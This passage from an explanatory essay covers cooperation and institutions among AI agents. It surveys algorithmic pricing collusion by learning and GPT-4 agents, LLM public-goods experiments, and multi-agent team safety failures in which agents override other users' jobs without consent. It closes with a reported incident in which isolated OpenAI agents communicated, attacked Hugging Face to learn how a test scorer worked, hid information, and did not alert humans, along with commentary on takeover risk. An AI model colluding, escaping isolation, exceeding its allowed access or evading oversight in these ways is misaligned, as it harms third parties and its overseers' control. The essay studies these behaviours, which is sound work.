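The institution's rules produced nearly all of the market's efficiency. The welfare theorem assumes that traders pursue their own preferences, but these programs had no strategy, no memory and no sense of fairness. Only the budget rule resembled self-interest, because it ensured that every trade created some value. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the random traders' prices settle near the competitive level only when supply and demand have certain shapes, so a market can be efficient without intelligent traders but may need them to reach the competitive price. Gains also varied more erratically among individual random traders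 than among people.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Smarter traders can make a market worse for everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated firms whose prices were set by programs that learned by trial and error. The programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, pairs of firms typically earned profits 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. For example, if the firms would have earned 100 under competition and 150 under a monopoly, they earned between 135 and 145.

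When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The same kind of retaliation sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here it sustained cooperation between sellers at the expense of buyers, who had no say in the game. Self-interest was enough to produce this pattern without any sense of fairness.

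Language models can reach a similar result much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told pairs of pricing agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 to seek long-run profit. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. In their written plans, the agents mentioned the danger of a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions raised or lowered prices considerably.

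Outside the laboratory, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

Competition law mostly forbids agreements, and these programs made none. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues proposed a monitor that watches for signs of collusion between language models and a controller that raises penalties step by step. Together, these would work like the court in the prisoner's dilemma.

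### Do models that reason more contribute less?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted Gürerk's experiment for language models. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy chose between a group with sanctions and one without. The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They told the models the rules but not what to aim for.

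| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models. One o1-mini agent explained that without sanctions it could maximise its own payoff by contributing nothing, the standard game-theoretic answer. The ordinary models cooperated, but unlike people, they relied on rewarding one another and almost never punished. This worked well among identical cooperators, but it might not have deterred a committed free rider.

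Sanctions could also leave agents worse off. Agents running o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. This result comes from a single run, as do the results for o1-preview. The other models had five runs each.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later results do not support a simple rule that reasoning makes models selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven developers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, as one would expect when the last round is known. In *Reputation, Strategy, and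 Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three recent reasoning models cooperated about 62 per cent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42 per cent with those who had a bad one. The partner's actual play had an even stronger effect.

Some models seem to bargain even when there is nothing to bargain over. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping. Some models withheld help anyway, even though they had a cooperative objective and understood it. In their written reasoning, they described help as leverage or as something to trade.

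Peer punishment seems to be a poor institution for language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models tended to punish high contributors, and that allowing punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. This resembles what happened in some of Herrmann's cities, but revenge does not explain the models' behavior. They often punished high contributors in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge, and the amount of punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to how much it dealt out next.

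Institutions that do not depend on volunteers to punish seem more promising. In *CoopEval* (2026), recent models generally defected in one-off dilemmas, and the most effective remedies were contracts that attached payments to outcomes and mediators that chose on the players' behalf. Both worked even better when the models were under pressure to maximise their own payoffs. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) used simple learning programs that could vote to set up a Hobbesian sovereign, which then altered their rewards so that they learned to cooperate. A self-enforcing contract suits purely self-interested agents better than the institution Fehr and Gächter tested on students, which needed some angry people to make it work.

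### Students, models and ideal reasoners

All of these players differ from the ideally rational agents of game theory. Students in a laboratory play for small sums, know that researchers are watching, and bring habits of fairness. Some also misunderstand the game. James Andreoni estimated in 1995 that about half the people who cooperated in his public goods experiments were confused about their incentives, while the other half understood that free riding paid better and cooperated anyway. A high contribution may therefore reflect kindness or confusion, but it doesn't show that cooperating was the rational choice.

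Language models pose an additional problem because their training data includes descriptions of the experiments. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve fairly small models through more than 9,000 simulations of well-known games. In the public goods game, most models began by contributing about as much as people do, but none matched human contributions by the end. Allowing costly punishment lowered contributions in four of nine models. Reversing the order of two options changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, which could not happen to an agent that cared only about the payoffs.

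Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs to test whether models would respond to them or repeat patterns from their training data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. In the altered version, the player who refused received 40 points, so a self-interested player should have refused any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its minimum at 40, and it was the only reasoning model tested. This may help explain why reasoning models contribute less to public goods. Training them to reason may bring them closer to the self-interested agents of the theory, who would contribute nothing without an effective threat.

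A student who wins money in an experiment can spend it afterwards, but it is not clear that a model has any interest in winning tokens. A model plays for points because the instructions mention them or because its training made it respond to them, so its choices may be poor evidence of what it would do if its own goals were at stake.

Copies of one model also behave differently from a population of separate agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose between roads after receiving the same traffic forecast. The agents shared a model and reacted in similar ways, which made their journeys long. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour, but no agent did. A rule that works for people with varied habits may fail for agents that all make the same guess about what the others will do.

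### Who is responsible in a team?

Agents can also fail without a conflict of interest. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran the same Claude model and shared the same goals. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

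The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which to give up. Of the 100 patients in a test group, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed the program to treat at most 14, so staying within it meant missing at least half the cases.

A single agent usually put safety first, but a team of one manager and eight programmers did so much less often. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So how a model behaves on its own may reveal little about how it behaves in a team.

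Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it was missing cases, or try to fix it. Once the researchers allowed for these three behaviours, the average advantage of single agents shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility clearly accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

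Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did group chats. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The agents' goals were good enough, and the problems came mostly from how duties were divided. Legislators could make the same mistake if they assume that well-meaning officials don't need clear responsibilities.

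In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a setting closer to politics, in which each agent served a different person and all the agents drew on the same limited resource. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one environment, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved only 30 per cent when they could talk to one another and 7 per cent when they could not.

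The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between four and seven times a session on average, while agents running Opus 5 never did. Sessions with such interference usually had better total results. Judging agents by total value would therefore favour those that override other people's claims, which is the kind of trade Rawls wanted principles of justice to rule out.

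The rules that helped differed by task. A leader who ranked jobs by value improved the use of the shared computing budget at every team size. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent with a coordinator. For agents placing group orders for food or travel, appointing a leader made almost no difference, but requiring an agent to read its messages before confirming the order helped a great deal. In most of the failed orders, the request had been sent in time but the agent had not yet seen it.

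A coordinator avoids many of these problems because it receives everyone's requests and has nobody to disagree with. But Kant's master has a similar advantage. The coordinator in the experiments had no interests of its own, so the experiments could not test what would happen if it favoured one of its users.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated on a far larger scale without being asked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. They had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which sometimes made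 mistakes, so some details remain uncertain.

Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the work, but believed an automated scorer would disqualify cheaters. Most seem to have joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and classified 97 as interested in the scorer, although it did not have time to check this classification carefully.

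As METR understands it, OpenAI had never installed the check that the agents feared. The agents' belief in it deterred them from simply submitting the answers, but it also gave them a reason to attack the enforcement.

The attack fits Bostrom's argument in some respects. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or access credentials, which would be useful for many purposes. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She worries that later agents could maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company and gradually take control of it.

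However, the agents mostly sought access to pass a test. Some risked ending their own runs early to gather information for the others, which would be surprising if they cared mainly about their own survival. It is consistent with instrumental reasoning if they thought they had already failed their own tasks. The incident supports the claim that capable agents may seek some forms of power, but it is only weak evidence that they would try to disempower humanity. METR did not investigate whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

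A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do that. This explains the agents' interest in the scorer better than their generosity. They often shared discoveries that could not improve their own scores, and METR saw no sign of them free riding on one another's work. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings, but METR did not examine this.

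The rules failed too, even though many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also questioned whether it was ethical, but such doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Like the police officers in the coup example, it based its decision on what its colleagues were doing. In roughly 1,300 agent records, METR found at most six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which it tried to.

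Better isolation and solvable tasks might have prevented the attack without changing the agents' goals, so the failure of the rules probably best explains why it happened when it did. A narrow goal explains most of what the agents wanted, and it led them to a company unrelated to their test because access was useful. The agents also had working institutions of their own. They divided up tasks, asked one another to hold off on risky steps, and respected some vetoes. When one agent asked permission to email a researcher for access to data, another refused on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed. But only the agents had a veto, so Hugging Face could not use one to stop them.
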